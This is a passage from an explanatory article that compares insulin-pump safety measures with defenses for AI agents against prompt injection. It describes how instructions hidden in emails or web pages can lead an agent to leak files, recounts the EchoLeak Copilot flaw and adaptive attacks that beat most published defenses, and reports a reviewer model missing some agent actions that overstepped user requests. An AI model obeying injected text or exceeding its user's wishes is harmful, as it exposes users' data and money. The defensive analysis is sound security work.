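The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions count as devices or how its risk ratings relate to the existing device classes. In the paper, the FDA proposes no separate rules for agents but asks whether they need extra oversight. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. According to Taylor, draft guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

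### When the data contain instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, the model treats text in that material as an instruction. For example, if a user asks an agent to summarize the week's email, text in one message might lead the agent to send private files to a stranger. A false glucose reading can change only the size of a dose, but an injected instruction can change the agent's goal.

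In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an outsider's email make the assistant leak a company's internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, a remedy that was not available to owners of the MiniMed 508 pump, and reported that no customers had been affected.

Developers defend against prompt injection partly by training models to ignore injected instructions and by filtering them out. These defenses often do much better in their developers' own tests than against a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When they adapted their attacks to each defense, more than 90% succeeded against most of the defenses.

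Training has nevertheless helped. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on a test version of its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. By November it reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model with better protections, against an attacker that adapted and could try many times. The two tests were not identical, so the figures are better evidence that the rate fell than of how much it fell. Newer models may do better. But if an agent met one hostile page a day and each attack had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded within a year would be about 97%.

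Another approach limits what injected text can do even if the model is fooled. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues split the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, so text in an email cannot add a step to the plan. The other reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before each action.

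CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark with a provable security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The guarantee depends on rules that someone has to write, and it doesn't stop a false statement in an email from ending up in the summary the user reads. GlucOS is similar in that it limits the dose without judging whether the reading is true.

### The safeguards one by one

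The table pairs each safeguard in insulin delivery with its closest counterpart for an AI agent. These pairings are inferences. The FDA's discussion paper applies some of the same ideas, including human checkpoints, to medical AI. The research on prompt injection, however, borrows mainly from software security and does not discuss insulin pumps.

| Safeguard | In insulin delivery | For an agent |
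|---|---|---|
| Approved sources | The controller accepts only authorized types of sensor | A list of websites, senders and tools the agent may use |
| Authentication | Shows that a reading came from the paired sensor | Verified senders and signed files |
| Limits on action | Caps on basal rate and insulin on board | Spending caps, read-only access, no outgoing messages |
| Fallback | Programmed basal rate | Stop and ask, or leave a draft |
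| Independent confirmation | Fingerstick | A check through another channel, such as a phone call |
| Logs | Record of commands, alarms and lost connections | Record of what the agent read and did |
| Human check | The user answers alarms and doubts odd readings | The user approves actions |

Limiting an agent to approved sources helps when one trusted party controls all of a source's content, as with a company's own price list. It helps much less with an inbox or a website with comments, because strangers write part of the content. A sensor of an approved type can be faulty, but it can't pass on a stranger's message.

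Authentication has a similar gap. It would help by stopping someone from impersonating a colleague, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the outsider's email could really have come from the address it showed. A pump should normally obey a valid command from its paired controller, but an agent that has verified who wrote a message still has to determine whether it should follow the instructions in it.

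The evidence is best for limits on action, since CaMeL's guarantee comes from them. Experience with insulin also suggests how to set them. A cap on each payment, like a cap on each bolus, doesn't limit the total, because an agent that may send $50 at a time can still send it 100 times. A daily cap limits the total, as the limit on insulin on board does in OpenAPS. Commands that set a state are also safer than commands that add to one. If a fault repeats "set the monthly transfer to $50", nothing more happens, whereas each repeat of "send $50" sends another $50. The original OpenAPS relied on temporary basal rates for the same reason.

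Fallback carries over better to some tasks than others. An agent that stops while drafting a letter does no harm, but one that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them split between two systems. An insulin system can use one fallback that suits most people for a few hours, whereas an agent needs one for each kind of task. For some tasks, the best choice is to change nothing until every step is ready.

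Independent confirmation should work for AI agents at least as well as it does for glucose readings, though there is little direct evidence. If an emailed invoice gives new bank details, a call to a number already on file can show whether they are genuine, much as a fingerstick can show whether a sensor reading is right. Having a second model read the same email is a weaker check because text that misled one model may mislead the other, just as two sensors from the same faulty lot may share an error.

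Anthropic tried to avoid that weakness in a feature it released for its coding agent in March 2026. A second model reviews the agent's proposed actions against the user's requests without seeing the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

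As with rare faults, most blocks would be false alarms if dangerous actions were rare. If 10 actions in 100,000 were dangerous, a reviewer with those error rates would catch about eight and wrongly block about 400, so only 2% of its blocks would be correct. That is tolerable if the agent tries a safer way after a block, but it would be much worse if every block stopped the work and called the user.

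Logs do not prevent harm in either field, but they help people find out what happened. An agent's log should include the text the agent read as well as its actions. Otherwise an investigator would have the same problem as someone whose pump log shows that a wrong dose was delivered correctly. An investigator may be able to find an injected instruction in the saved text, whereas the true glucose at 3 a.m. cannot be recovered unless someone measured it.

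Developers rely most on the human check, and it weakens in the same way in both fields. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. It is unclear from that figure, as from the 98.9% in the Chinese hospital trial, whether people were checking. But anyone who has approved dozens of harmless requests is likely to read the next one less carefully, as with pump alarms. Limiting what the agent can do should help people check more carefully by reducing the number of requests. In 2025 Anthropic reported that confining the agent to approved files and network addresses cut requests by 84%.

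### Where the comparison breaks down

An insulin controller regulates one number, blood glucose, mainly by adjusting insulin delivery. Engineers know roughly how much insulin is dangerous for a given person, so they can set a cap in units of insulin. An AI agent's actions have no common unit. A limit on the number of emails, for example, would count a trivial email the same as one that discloses a customer database. A company can restrict an agent to a few actions that the company understands well, but this removes much of the reason for using a general agent.

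An insulin controller also gets feedback on its errors that an AI agent may not get. A small overdose shows up in the next few glucose readings, and the controller can hold back insulin. If an agent sends a file to the wrong person, its later inputs may never show the mistake.

Deliberate attacks also matter more for agents. An attacker had to be near the patient to exploit the old pump weaknesses, but anyone can put text on a web page, and one page can affect every agent that reads it. A cap that protects against random faults may not protect against an attacker who looks for harmful actions within it.

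Unlike a decision about insulin, many of an agent's actions can wait a day. Suppose paying a forged invoice would cost $10,000 and paying a real one late would cost $100. By the rule for defibrillators and insulin corrections, the agent should pay at once only if it is more than 99% likely that the invoice is real. Confirming the invoice with a ten-minute phone call is nearly always better than relying on such an estimate.

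The comparison works best for narrow agents. A program that pays invoices from known suppliers, up to a fixed sum, is fairly similar to an insulin controller, and UpDoc is even more similar. The comparison is weakest for an agent with access to someone's whole computer and a request as vague as "sort out my affairs".

### Better models or tighter limits?

Developers disagree about how much to rely on model training. Those who favor it argue that restrictions make agents less useful. CaMeL lost seven percentage points on its benchmark, and in many real tasks the next step depends on the data, such as when an agent follows the steps in a colleague's email. A fixed plan can't handle those tasks well, but a model that can infer what its user wants might. Training also protects against mistakes that no rule anticipated, and the attack rates that Anthropic reported fell quickly.

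People who favor restricted design answer that a low average failure rate is poor protection against an attacker who can keep trying. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any consequential action. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advised designers to limit the damage instead. That same month, OpenAI, which trains its models to resist these attacks, also wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

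The insulin studies support using limits, although they tested a different kind of failure. In Kwon and colleagues' simulations, safety training did not generalize to new patients, and a separate check on each action recovered much of the loss. This supports adding a layer outside the learned program, but the check still depended on the sensor, so such a layer also needs information or limits of its own.

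Training an agent makes its errors less frequent, and limiting its actions reduces the harm from the errors that remain. Good training may be enough for actions that are easy to undo, such as sorting files into folders with a backup. For payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, the limits should hold even if the model has been completely fooled, just as an insulin pump's dose cap should hold whatever the sensor reads.
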